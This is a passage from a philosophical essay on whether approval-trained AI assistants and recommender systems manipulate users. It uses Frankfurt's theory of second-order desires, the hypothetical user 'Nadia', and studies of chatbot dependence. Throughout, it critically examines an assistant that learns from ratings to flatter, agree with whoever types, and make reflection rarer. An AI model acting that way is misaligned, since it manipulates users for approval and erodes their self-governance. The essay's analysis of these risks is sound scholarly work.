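Brown's own argument is about recommender systems that nobody need be using to exploit anyone. He thinks such systems tend to set people's actions against their second-order desires simply because of the data they learn from. To see why, consider a simplified version of the formula a social media platform might use to score posts, which Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

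$$V = P(\text{like}) + 3P(\text{comment}) + 10P(\text{share}) + 4T - 6P(\text{fake account}) - 7P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10P(\text{clickbait})$$

Here each $P$ is an estimated probability, $T$ is how long the platform expects the person to spend on the post, and the posts with the highest scores $V$ appear first. The last three terms lower the score of posts that are likely to be fake, unreliable or clickbait, so platforms don't optimize for engagement alone. But no term represents whether the person wants to be someone who watches this sort of thing.

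The platform could safely leave that out if behaviour revealed it, but Brown thinks it doesn't. He draws on two papers from the 1970s by the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people's choices are not enough to infer their preferences. If you see a smoker light a cigarette, you can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward he thinks he deserves or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen proposed using other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

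In Brown's version, someone scrolls past video *x* and stops at video *y* for twelve seconds. The platform will probably recommend more videos like *y*. But she may think such videos waste her time and would rather see more like *x*, or she may not have watched *y* at all because her husband had started talking to her.

This shows that the platform lacks information about what she wants to want, but not that its recommendations will work against those wants. A system with no information about people's second-order desires might satisfy them about as often as it frustrated them. Brown's conclusion also requires that what holds people's attention is disproportionately what they would rather not be drawn to. He offers some support for this, since a few seconds of viewing time don't reflect a considered decision, and many people click on headlines about faded celebrities while wishing they didn't.

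Brown also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without any incentive, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, which supports Brown's argument. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the excess comes from the recommendations rather than from messages, games and boredom.

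The same experiment counts against Brown's stronger statements, such as the claim that one cannot infer second-order desires from behavioural data. Setting a limit on one's own phone is behaviour, and it is good evidence of which desires a person wants to act on. Brown has shown only that clicks and viewing time are the wrong behaviour to look at.

His argument applies to AI assistants, with one important difference. A recommender detects that Nadia has stopped scrolling, while an assistant reads what she writes. One evening she might write that she ought to close the app and just ring her sister, which is close to the discussion Sen asked for. But if the company trains the assistant on thumbs-up ratings, that sentence will have little effect on the reward. An assistant could therefore be much better than a recommender at finding out what users want to want, and still learn to act on the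 ratings.

A system may also give people no occasion to form second-order desires. If the next video starts by itself, a viewer can watch for an hour without asking whether she wants to be watching. Some critics of recommenders think this is the deeper problem, since the viewer stops actively wanting anything and passively watches whatever holds her attention. The volition test cannot detect this problem, because a person who never considers which desire should move her has no second-order volition for the system to frustrate.

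### When the assistant shapes the endorsement too

If Nadia approves of her wish for reassurance, the assistant may have caused that approval too. Suppose it often told her that looking after her own feelings was healthy and that she had been too accommodating for years. These replies would have made her both want reassurance more and approve of wanting it. The volition test then gives a perverse result, because an assistant that changed only what she wanted would count as manipulative, while one that also made her approve of wanting it would not.

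Frankfurt held that if a person truly identifies with a desire, it makes no difference how she came to do so. Even in his 1971 essay, he allowed that causes outside a person's control might make her will free. He later explained identification partly in terms of satisfaction, by which he meant having no interest in changing one's condition. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) objects that satisfaction does not make a person free if it merely happens to her, so we also need to know how she came to be satisfied.

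The objection is especially strong in Nadia's case because reassurance is meant to make people feel satisfied. An assistant that is reassuring enough could make almost anyone content with their desires, including their desire for reassurance.

Frankfurt's own essay also offers some support for the objection. Course notes from Pomona College quote him as saying that a person whose will matches his second-order volitions can still feel that he lacks free will, if he realises that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If only the match matters, it is hard to see why this should trouble anyone. Contented Nadia might well feel something similar if she reread her conversations and saw where her new opinion of herself came from.

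Other philosophers have added a condition about how a person came to endorse her desires. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a theory similar to Frankfurt's, required "procedural independence", meaning that a person's endorsement counts only if influences such as deception and manipulation have not undermined her ability to reflect critically. This is plausible as an account of autonomy, but it can't make the volition test work as a definition of manipulation, because to apply it we would already need to know whether someone had manipulated her.

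John Christman's 1991 condition comes closer to avoiding this circle. Roughly, a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be reasonably rational and not be deceiving herself, and her ability to reflect must be unimpaired. We could test this on Nadia by showing her one conversation from each week, in order, and asking whether she minds how the replies changed. If she is appalled, her earlier contentment shouldn't reassure us much. If she doesn't mind, the result is harder to interpret, because the conversations may have given her the standards she uses to judge them. Christman can say that something impaired her ability to reflect, but he then has to explain which influences do that and which merely change someone's mind.

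It would be too strict to require that a person's second-order volitions owe nothing to anyone else. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) defends a "relational" view, on which preferences and interests don't exist beforehand but arise through a person's dealings with parents, friends, teachers and tools. If something like this is right, Nadia never had purely independent volitions for the assistant to disturb. The paper also points out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position or context of its own and exists only in relation to the user's. A friend who listened to Nadia every evening would have other commitments and would sometimes get bored, which would limit how much agreement she could get from the friendship.

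Two cases in Brown's article suggest a better way to draw the line. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations helped change how she saw her desires by raising a question that she then answered for herself. Brown contrasts such cases with an invented one. Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her conservative relatives. In fact, the platform chose the content mainly because of the London neighbourhood where she lives.

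Both women form new second-order desires because of a recommender, and both might be happy with them, but Farah's rest on a false belief about why she was seeing the posts. The same could be true of Nadia's approval of her wish for reassurance. If she approves because she thinks a neutral observer has examined the quarrel and found her in the right, she is mistaken about how the assistant works. Her approval would carry more weight if she still approved after learning that the assistant tends to agree with whoever is typing.

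None of this shows that Frankfurt was wrong about free will. Suppose another woman came to the same contented view as Nadia through years of talking to a sensible aunt, and the two now have exactly the same desires and opinions. Frankfurt could be right that they are equally free. But whether someone has manipulated Nadia depends on what happened to her, just as whether a painting is a forgery depends on who painted it, so we can't settle the question by examining only her present state of mind.

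### Honest influences and welcome manipulation

The test also misclassifies cases in which nobody doubts where the person's second-order volitions came from. Suppose a patient has decided to have an operation, and a nurse accurately describes its risks. The patient becomes frightened and cancels. She wanted her wish to get well to win out over her fear, and she is ashamed that it didn't. According to the test, the nurse manipulated her, because the nurse's words led her to act on a desire she did not want to be moved by, even though the words were true and she had a right to hear them.

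An assistant could easily end up in the nurse's position. Suppose Nadia asks an assistant what a message from her sister means, and it tells her, correctly, that the message is probably sarcastic. Nadia sends back something cruel, while wishing she were a calmer person. We would not want assistants to mislead users about sarcasm to protect their second-order volitions.

The obvious fix is to count only influences that exploit the unwanted desire. The nurse wasn't relying on the patient's fear. A salesman who dwelt on the same risks because frightened patients buy his herbal treatment would be relying on it, even if every word he said was true. This seems right to me, but the two cases differ in why each speaker chose those words, not in anything about the patient's will. The revised test therefore needs something like an intention after all. Training on user feedback may provide a substitute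 for intention, since it makes a kind of reply more common *because* users respond to it. Whether that is close enough to exploiting a weakness depends on how much an influencer has to know about what it is doing.

Other influences seem manipulative even though the person welcomes the result. In the earlier example, a woman told her partner that his mother was coming so that he would clean the house. He might discover that he likes living in a clean house and be pleased to have become someone who wants one, but she still manipulated him. A defender of the stronger version of the test can reply that the relevant desire is the one he acted on that afternoon, which was to be ready for a visit. He wanted to be moved by that desire only because he assumed there would be a visit, and he would have disowned it if he had known the truth.

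This answer works for lies but not for pressure. Imagine a smoker who has wanted for years to want to quit. His wife sulks whenever he lights a cigarette, and makes him feel guilty about their children, until he quits. He has no false beliefs, and he now acts on the desire he wanted to act on. By Frankfurt's standard, she has brought his will into line with his volitions. Many people would still call the sulking and guilt trips manipulative, but add that they don't much mind them in this case. The volition test leaves no room for this judgement, because under it a person's approval of the outcome settles whether the method was manipulative.

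If being grateful for an influence meant that it wasn't manipulation, an assistant that frightened or shamed its users into habits they wanted would be excused, and we couldn't say that it had manipulated them for their own good.

### Which self should judge

Often there is no single, settled answer to what Nadia wants to be moved by, although I have written so far as if there were. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. He suggests that she might have formed this second-order desire only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Before then, there may have been no definite fact about whether she endorsed her career.

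Volitions also change over time. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses this as a problem for personalised AI advisers, which would help people live by their own values instead of a built-in creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of her "aspirational self", the person she would like to be. It gives the advice that seems most likely to narrow the gap between the two.

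Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks such an adviser whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a strict vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The adviser misunderstood her in the first place.
- It understood her, but she has since changed her mind.
- She still holds the value and is making excuses, or doesn't know herself very well.

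If the adviser sticks to the values the user started with, which Lang calls "dropping anchor", it may hold her to an aim she has outgrown. If it accepts whatever she says now, which he calls "chasing the horizon", it may help her talk herself out of something she still believes in. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these approaches the Anchoring Problem.

The volition test faces the same problem. Suppose that in January Nadia wanted to be someone who patches up quarrels, but by April she no longer cares about this and is happy to be guided by her wish for reassurance. By her January wishes, the assistant has led her to act on a desire she didn't want to be moved by, but by her April wishes it has not. It would be wrong to let her January wishes settle the question, since people outgrow their aims, and the law lets them rewrite wills and leave marriages for that reason. But if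 her April wishes always settle it, any influence that changes people thoroughly enough will pass the test.

Asking which desires a person endorses whenever she happens to reflect may not settle this. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who thinks that someone acting against their better judgement is divided between two ways of valuing things. A vegetarian who sometimes eats meat at dinner treats its taste as a reason from one perspective, but not from the perspective she endorses on reflection. She can't settle the conflict by weighing the reasons, because what counts as a reason depends on which perspective she takes. Lang thinks an adviser should by default side with the perspective she endorses on reflection, though not in every case.

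His counterexample is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong and feeling guilty about it. Huck disowns his desire to help, even though it is a decent one. If a friend had strengthened Huck's sympathy by truthfully telling him about Jim's family, the friend would be a manipulator under the volition test. Perhaps Huck's sympathy was an early sign of values he had yet to understand. If so, someone's disowning a desire today doesn't show that the influence behind it worked against them.

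Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason about the change together. The adviser would ask the user what she used to believe, how she felt about its advice, and why the old aim no longer seems right. She would have to prove only that she really holds her new values, not that they are better. If she felt she had betrayed herself, that would suggest she is making excuses, whereas if the old aim now felt foreign to her, that would suggest a real change. If the evidence didn't favor either explanation, the adviser would leave its models unchanged for the time being.

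A good friend might do much the same, and I think this would often work for changes that come from elsewhere in a person's life. It works less well when the adviser may have caused the change. In April, Nadia would probably say that her old aim seems foreign to her, and she would have plenty of reasons ready after rehearsing them with the assistant for three months. Lang also suggests asking for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and unexplained. Slow drift would therefore get less scrutiny, although we would expect slow drift from an assistant that makes its user like reassurance a little more each evening.

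Lang discusses the risk that an adviser will shape the values it is supposed to track, which he calls the Interference Problem. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user may accept a machine's false description of her and then come to fit it. He thinks the risk is manageable if advisers are cautious by default and users can choose how strongly to be influenced, and he points out that advertisers, friends and relatives already influence people's values. But his adviser is meant to bring users closer to their aspirations, whereas an assistant trained on approval has an incentive to accept Nadia's account of herself in April, because few users enjoy hearing that they are making excuses.

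### Manipulation or a loss of autonomy

Frankfurt's standard example of someone who fails the test is an addict who hates his addiction but takes the drug anyway. He may have become addicted without anyone manipulating him, for example by starting the drug on a doctor's orders with full information, and the drug itself can't manipulate anyone. He has lost autonomy because he isn't governing himself in the way he wants to. Manipulation can cause this loss, but so can bad luck, illness and honest information.

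The test doesn't detect every loss of autonomy either. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint acts on his desire to stay alive, and he would almost certainly want to act on that desire. He therefore passes the test, even though the robber has plainly interfered with his control over his life.

So I think the volition test is better for detecting one kind of harm than for defining manipulation. A company could use it without settling any of the philosophical disputes. It could randomly assign users to the assistant or a less agreeable version of it, then ask them whether they are acting on desires they would rather not act on. If the more agreeable version left many more people in regretful Nadia's position, that would be a strong reason to change it, even if everyone agreed that the company had manipulated nobody. Regretful Nadia would have a legitimate complaint either way, just as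 someone injured by a badly designed ladder has a complaint against a manufacturer who never meant to hurt her.

The survey would reveal no problem in contented Nadia's case, because she would say in April that she was acting on the desires she wanted to act on. To find out whether she had grounds for complaint, one would have to read the assistant's replies and ask whether they gave her reasons she could assess and whether she could have noticed how they were affecting her.

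## Addiction and the user with no view about their own desires

Regretful Nadia and contented Nadia disagree about whether it is good to want so much reassurance, but both have thought about it, and a third Nadia might not have. Most evenings she opens the app and some evenings she rings her sister, depending on which she feels like more. She has no preference about which desire she acts on, and if someone asked, she would have to work one out on the spot. In Frankfurt's terms she is a wanton, at least about this, and his comparison of three drug addicts shows how she differs from the other two Nadias.

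### Three addicts

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt describes people physically addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and sides with his desire to stay off the drug, so when he takes it anyway, it feels like a defeat.

The willing addict likes being addicted, and if his craving began to weaken, he would try to strengthen it. In Frankfurt's view his will still isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But his act has two explanations, his addiction and his wish to be moved by it, and Frankfurt held that he could be morally responsible for taking the drug because of the second.

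The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. As the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* point out, he may both want the drug and want not to take it, just as the unwilling addict does. He need not be stupid or impulsive, and he may plan carefully how to get the drug. His will isn't free either, according to Pomona College's notes, because he has no second-order volitions for it to match.

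Each addict corresponds to a version of Nadia. Suppose that in each case the assistant caused the desire she acts on. The volition test and its stronger version, which excuses any influence whose result the user endorses, then give these verdicts:

| Addict | Version of Nadia | Volition test | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Regretful | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Willing | Contented | No verdict | Not manipulative |
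| Wanton | Has no view | No verdict | No verdict |

The company's usage data could look the same for all three.

### The techno-wanton

A techno-wanton is a user who has no second-order volition about her use of some technology, so her use depends only on which desire is strongest at the time. Frankfurt did not propose this category, which is reconstructed from his account of the wanton. The term describes the user, and knowing whether the assistant is also a wanton would not help us understand Nadia.

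A person can be a techno-wanton in only one part of her life. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's notes, a drug addict likewise acts wantonly with respect to his addiction if he forms no volition for or against the drug. Nadia may have firm views about what kind of colleague she wants to be but none about her evenings with the assistant.

The techno-wanton has formed no judgement about her desires, so she doesn't fit the usual picture of addiction, in which a craving overpowers someone's better judgement. The volition test doesn't cover her, and this gives companies a bad incentive. A company that had to pass the test could try to give users desires they approve of, but it could also keep them from thinking about their desires at all.

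We could repair the test by asking what she *would* want to be moved by if she thought about it. Hartford and Stein (2022), in *Addiction, autonomy, and the Internet*, take roughly this approach to persuasive design, technology that companies build to change behaviour. They find it easier to justify when it encourages behaviour that people would endorse on reflection. This works if her answer is stable. If Nadia would say on any calm afternoon that she would rather ring her sister, the assistant has led her away from something she cares about. But her answer might depend on who asked her, or on whether her sister had just forgotten her birthday. In that case she has no hidden view to discover, and the repaired test gives no answer either.

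Nadia may have no view about her own desires partly because of the assistant. Before she had it, if her sister sent a cold message at nine in the evening, she might leave a friend a voicemail and do the washing-up until the friend rang back an hour later. While she waited, she might ask herself whether she wanted to be someone who keeps score. Now the assistant replies within seconds, tells her that anyone would be hurt, and offers to draft an answer. It doesn't discourage her from reflecting, but it removes the discomfort that would have prompted her to.

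She might also have lost her view without ever rejecting it. In January she wanted to patch up quarrels, but she may have thought about that less each week because the conversations were always about what her sister had done. There is a good case that her January view still counts until she replaces it, much as a will stays valid if its author forgets about it. A teenager who has taken every quarrel to an assistant since he was twelve is harder to judge, because he may have no earlier view to go back to.

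Frankfurt described another way of ending up without a volition. If someone has conflicting second-order desires and can't resolve them, she may have no preference about which first-order desire should move her. He thought that in severe cases this would make her a bystander to her own actions. An agreeable assistant could contribute to this. For example, Nadia might write on Monday that she ought to be more forgiving and on Thursday that she has to stop being a doormat, and the assistant might agree both times.

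Showing that the assistant is responsible would require comparing Nadia with how she would have been without it. Even if the assistant made the difference, that alone wouldn't justify a complaint, since a good novel or a new baby can also stop someone thinking about her sister for months. Unlike a novel, though, an assistant can be repeatedly trained on user feedback, which can make it less likely to prompt users to stop and think. If users give lower ratings to replies that ask whether they want to spend their evenings this way, training will make such replies rarer. For instance, the versions of Meta's chatbot trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions, although these were not necessarily invitations to reflect.

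### Dopamine, habit and addictive design

The most popular account of technology addiction, in its simple form, is that each notification releases dopamine, which feels good, so the user comes back for more. Hartford and Stein explain that research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson contradicts this, because dopamine seems to produce wanting more than it produces liking. People can want something they know they don't like, and get no real satisfaction from it. This weakens what Hartford and Stein call the "hedonic defense", the argument that heavy use shows a product gives people what they enjoy.

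However, whether someone likes what they want is a separate question from whether they want to want it. A runner may get little pleasure from running and still be glad that she wants to run, while someone who loves gossip may wish he didn't. So even a perfect measurement of someone's dopamine would not show which of Frankfurt's addicts they resembled. The dopamine explanation also fits Nadia's assistant less well than it fits social media. Hartford and Stein write that unreliable rewards, like those of a slot machine, produce a larger dopamine response than reliable ones. An assistant that reassures her every time provides a reliable reward, though some replies will please her more than others.

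Another version of the account defines addiction by loss of control instead of chemistry. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay about phones and other screens, draws on Frankfurt to treat addiction as a structural inability to make one's second-order desires effective, and argues that most phone users don't have it. In one survey it cites, 74% of more than 3,000 students had tried to spend less time on their phones. But most people also say they want to sleep more, and failing to do so doesn't make them addicts. For most people, deleting an app or changing a setting works. The essay concludes that desire often arises before people have had time to evaluate it, but that they can usually regain control afterwards.

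This definition sensibly avoids counting everyone with a phone as an addict, but it covers only the unwilling addict. A user who has never formed a second-order desire about an app can't fail to make that desire effective, so by this definition she isn't addicted however much she uses it. The definition also excludes the willing addict, who has the will he wants but whose body depends on the drug as much as an unwilling addict's. Hartford and Stein allow for more cases, because they think that something can threaten or compromise a person's autonomy without defeating it. They add that having to keep resisting is itself a burden. But their account still applies most naturally to someone who is trying to resist.

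We could also talk about habits instead of addictions, partly because, as Hartford and Stein warn, diagnosing people too readily trivialises psychiatric disorders. A habit is something a person does without deciding to each time, because she has done it so often. It can be hard to break and can go against her intentions, so the word covers much of what people mean when they say they are addicted to an app. But a habit is not an illness, and some habits are good. If Nadia often opens the app without noticing, she doesn't need clinical treatment, and moving the app off her home screen may help.

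This describes her evenings better than the dopamine account does. But a person can act from habit without being a wanton. People brush their teeth without thinking about it, and nearly all of them would be glad to be moved by a desire for clean teeth. They are acting on a view they settled long ago. A wanton can also deliberate every evening. Nadia might spend ten minutes choosing the best way to describe the quarrel to the assistant and never consider whether she wants to be describing it.

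These accounts all concern what is going on in the user, but one can also start from what the company did. Hartford and Stein discuss design features that encourage people to use a product more, such as streaks, autoplay and endless scrolling. They report that some philosophers object to the results using Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, the basic abilities and freedoms a person needs to live with dignity. On this view, excessive time online undermines some of those capabilities.

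The objection is stronger if the company could have provided the same benefits without the features that keep people hooked. Nadia's assistant could explain a message from her sister without agreeing with Nadia about everything. The objection is also stronger if users can't easily avoid the product. A gambler can stay away from casinos, but Hartford and Stein point out that people need the internet for work, banking and school, and can't keep only the useful parts. If Nadia's employer expects her to use the same assistant all day, she can't get rid of it to avoid using it in the evening.

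Under this approach, a company can be at fault whatever its users think of their own desires, which is an advantage. The approach also makes it harder to blame the customers. Hartford and Stein cite the anthropologist Natasha Schüll, who found that by the mid-1990s the gambling industry saw the medical diagnosis of excessive gambling as useful because it drew attention away from the machines and toward the weaknesses of a small minority of customers.

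But the approach needs a harm, and Hartford and Stein concede that the harm is hard to state when people still function well. Suppose Nadia sleeps properly, does her job and sees her friends often enough. She doesn't regret her evenings with the assistant, so it isn't obvious what she has to complain about. One possible answer, on the techno-wanton account, is that she no longer has any say in whether her quarrel with her sister continues, because that depends on how she feels at nine o'clock. If the assistant caused this, she has lost something, whether or not she has noticed, and the company may be at fault even if she isn't ill.

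### What studies of chatbot dependence have measured

Technical researchers have paid little attention to addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for work on various risks. Of 18,000 papers from 2025, they counted 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health, and they found only two on addiction. A keyword search will miss some relevant papers, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion. *Brainrot* argues for a change of priorities and does not report a new study of users.

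For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 people online in the summer of 2025. Participants lived in the United States, were aged 18 to 25, and used chatbots at least once a week. They rated how far they agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, described in their own words what dependence meant to them, and answered items from existing scales of AI attitudes, problematic use and dependence. Milton and colleagues treated the 74 who somewhat or strongly agreed as the dependent group and compared them with the other 216.

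The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not clearly distinguish the groups. Of 15 design features that might affect how much people used a chatbot, only the way it validated or supported their thoughts and feelings did. The typical dependent participant said that this somewhat increased their use. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so validation seems to matter even to people who mainly want help with work or study. These findings are correlational, so people who like validation may become dependent, or people who become dependent may start to like it.

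Several participants described consulting an assistant before reflecting, or instead of reflecting, which would worry someone who accepts the techno-wanton account. One reported that they "immediately ask AI for help before actually thinking about the solution". Another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, and a third used one to break down thoughts about relationships at any point in the day. But most of them put off thinking about a task or a decision, and their reports don't show that they had stopped asking which of their desires they should act on.

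Among the significant results that Milton and colleagues report, no item measures whether people want to be moved by their desire to use a chatbot. The closest is "I rely too much on AI chatbots", since "too much" implies some disapproval. The median answer among people who said they were dependent was 2 on a four-point scale, so the typical person in this group disagreed. That doesn't sound like the unwilling addict, but the item can't distinguish someone who is happy to be dependent from someone who has never thought about it.

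Milton and colleagues conclude that dependence reduces autonomy. They interpret their results using self-determination theory, in which autonomy includes endorsing one's own behaviour. But they infer the loss of autonomy from what participants wrote about handing over decisions, and a person can endorse handing over a decision, as people do when they let a friend choose the restaurant. They also mention Zhu, Coifman and Jin's (2026) analysis of Reddit discussions, which lists difficulty with self-regulation among the risks users describe. That again suggests someone trying to use a chatbot less and failing.

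A direct test would be awkward to design because asking people about a volition can create it. If a researcher asks Nadia whether she wants to be guided by her wish for reassurance, she will probably think about it and form a view. Researchers could let people say that they had never thought about it, and ask again a week later to see whether those with a view gave the same answer. They could also randomly assign people to an assistant that usually answers at once or to one that often asks what they want before answering. Questioning half of each group only at the end would help separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of the researchers' earlier questions.

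### Conflicted users and small matters

One objection is that most addicts are conflicted, so the techno-wanton hardly exists. Some evidence supports this, including the students who had tried to use their phones less. One of Milton and colleagues' participants admitted turning to chatbots too quickly while knowing it would probably be good to do the work unaided, and another described using them for emotional health as an unhealthy habit. These people resemble the unwilling addict, and the volition test covers them.

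But surveys of this kind are bad at finding wantons. Someone who says that she is dependent has already reflected on her use. A techno-wanton would be more likely to disagree that she is dependent, or to have no opinion. She would then be among the 216 participants whom Milton and colleagues classed as not dependent, along with people who really aren't. Her friends might notice her dependence sooner. The survey also asked participants about dependent people they knew, and one said that such people cared less about their own original thinking. This is only an outsider's impression and may be unfair, but it is the kind of evidence needed for a person who has nothing to report about herself.

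Wantons may also be more common among users of assistants than among drug addicts. A drug addict has to find money, hide his drug use and cope with withdrawal, and eventually one of these will probably make him ask whether he wants to keep using. Nadia's conversations are cheap and pleasant, and none has consequences bad enough to make her ask whether she wants to continue.

Everyone is also a wanton about small matters. Few people have a second-order volition about whether to be moved by a desire for tea or for coffee, and they are no worse off for it. Frankfurt accepted that adults sometimes act wantonly, and he classed young children as wantons. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes object that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person. So lacking such volitions can't always be bad, and calling Nadia a techno-wanton shouldn't imply that she is less than a person.

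Having no view about one's own desire matters when something important depends on that desire. Whether Nadia opens the app this evening is about as important as whether she has tea. Whether she is still on speaking terms with her sister in a year is much more important, but she never has to decide that. She only decides whether to open the app that evening, and she does this ninety times. Smoking is similar, since no single cigarette is worth agonising over. A rough way to tell which cases matter is to add up the small choices and ask whether the person would care about the total if someone showed it to her. Most people would not care about the total for a year of tea, for example.

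A more hopeful objection is that an assistant can prompt reflection as well as replace it. A person might never have considered her part in a quarrel until an assistant asked about it when no friend was awake. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that developers build assistants to strengthen users' memory, attention and critical thinking, and to encourage them to disengage. Cosmos Institute's essay similarly argues that people can strengthen their self-control by setting limits on their phone use and sticking to them, but acknowledges that resisting temptation dozens of times a day may be exhausting rather than good practice.

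This shows that the assistant's effect on reflection isn't inevitable, and it would be wrong to assume that every heavy user has stopped thinking. But Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for companies to encourage disengagement, and training on approval would not provide one unless users liked being asked about their use. The timing of the question also matters. If the assistant comforts Nadia for half an hour and then asks whether this is how she wants to spend her evenings, she will probably say yes. If it asks first, she may think of her sister. She could reread all her conversations without realising that the timing had made a difference, because the transcript would contain the answer she gave, not the one she would have given half an hour earlier.

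## Whether the influence is hidden or bypasses reasoning

Contented Nadia approves of her wish for reassurance, so asking how she feels about it won't settle whether the assistant manipulated her. Many philosophers would look instead at how the assistant's replies produced the wish. Some think manipulation has to be hidden from the person, and others think it has to bypass their reasoning. The two don't always go together. A lobbyist who secretly pays a columnist to make good arguments hides the payment, but readers can still assess the arguments. Someone who sulks until he gets his way does so openly, but gives the other person no argument to assess.

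### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. A vulnerability might be a bias most people share, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, or something personal, such as Nadia's fear of being the difficult sister. Hidden influence is the essential part of the account. Exploiting a vulnerability is the usual method, and targeting one person's vulnerabilities makes the method more effective.

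The hidden-influence account treats two cases differently because the influence is hidden in only one of them. In both, a woman loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first case, her friends want her to drink with them and parade martinis in front of her until she has one. In the second, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. According to the account, only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, even though she agrees that she made the better decision. She could see that the other friends were tempting her and could allow for that when she decided.

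Cass Sunstein objects that it is unclear what has to be hidden. Nobody knows everything that affects their choices, and a government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology behind them. The reply is that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on the packet can guess that health officials want to frighten him off smoking. But if alcohol companies had bribed the officials, hoping smokers would take up drinking instead, he would be wrong about why the same picture was there, and the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

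If a friend tells Nadia that anyone would be hurt by her sister's message, she can usually assume that the friend has thought about it and believes it. When the assistant writes the same sentence, it may have done so because similar sentences earned high ratings from other users, so Nadia can read every word and still be wrong about why the assistant wrote it.

### Manipulation in plain sight

The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation is obvious. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, discuss Anne Barnhill's example of a blatant guilt trip, in which a woman knows exactly what her mother is doing but feels guilty and gives in anyway. They also point out that people complain about manipulative advertisements, such as those for camping gear that appear after someone watches a documentary about the outdoors. If manipulation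 had to be hidden, anyone who noticed such an advertisement and called it manipulative would be misusing the word.

Ashton and Franklin accept the objection and side with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who hold that someone can manipulate us even if we are aware of it and know how it works. Ashton and Franklin contrast manipulation, which they think lacks the person's permission, with self-development, in which people choose to seek out experiences that will change them.

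Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that if the daughter could not resist the guilt trip, her mother coerced her, and if she could resist but didn't, she merely acted on a bad reason. But the mother has taken away none of her daughter's options, so the guilt trip is hard to call coercion. The reply also has no category for pressure that someone could resist but that wears her down, which many people would regard as typical of manipulation.

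A better defence is that there are different ways of knowing about an influence. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish "factive transparency", in which a user would say, if asked, that a platform is trying to steer her, from "engaged opacity", in which she knows this but is too absorbed to think of it. Nadia might tell a colleague over lunch that chatbots flatter everyone, then not think of this once while using one that evening. The distinction explains why people who know about social media's tricks can still fall for them. But it doesn't account for the guilt trip, because the daughter is thinking about little except the attempt to influence her.

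So manipulation probably doesn't have to be hidden. Whether it is hidden still matters, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may not resist it.

### Influence that nobody has noticed

The influence can be hidden from Nadia even if nobody hid it. She hasn't noticed how the replies changed between January and April, and neither has the company, because it was watching her ratings, which went up. The assistant need not have detected any change in her either.

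Strictly speaking, the hidden-influence account excludes such cases, because its defenders require that someone intended to hide the influence. Carroll and colleagues define covertness more broadly, as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They suggest that many systems may already be covert simply because people understand them so poorly.

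If we also drop the word "attempting", the definition becomes too broad, because it then covers influence that nobody intends. A woman who moves to Glasgow may pick up some of the accent without noticing, and nobody has manipulated her. The point about reliable assumptions distinguishes her case from Nadia's. She isn't wrong about why her neighbours talk as they do, whereas Nadia may well be wrong about why the assistant agrees with her. Influence like the assistant's depends on a mistake, even if nobody set out to cause the mistake.

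It is hard to measure how covert an influence is. The simplest method is to ask users whether they are aware of it, but Carroll and colleagues point out that users may be wrong about how a system works, and even its developers don't fully understand it. Asking can also prompt a false yes, since people tend to agree with what an interviewer proposes. If a researcher asks Nadia in April whether the assistant made her want more reassurance, she may say yes even if she hadn't noticed any such effect.

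Another method is to test how well users understand the system, for instance by asking them to predict what it will do. The idea is that an influence is less likely to be covert if people understand where it comes from. But Carroll and colleagues think complex systems are hard to understand this well, and what researchers do know often stays in technical papers. Even a user who had read those papers might not notice when an assistant was flattering her.

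A narrower test might work better. We could ask Nadia what the assistant would say if her sister typed in her sister's side of the quarrel. Suppose Nadia predicts that it would tell her sister to apologise, but it tells her sister that anyone would be hurt. Nadia would then be wrong to think that it wouldn't side with her sister too, and that belief is what makes its agreement with Nadia persuasive. She could answer without knowing how companies train assistants, and the question doesn't give away the answer. However, the test wouldn't show whether Nadia had noticed any change in what she wants.

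### Flattery, selective framing and emotional appeals

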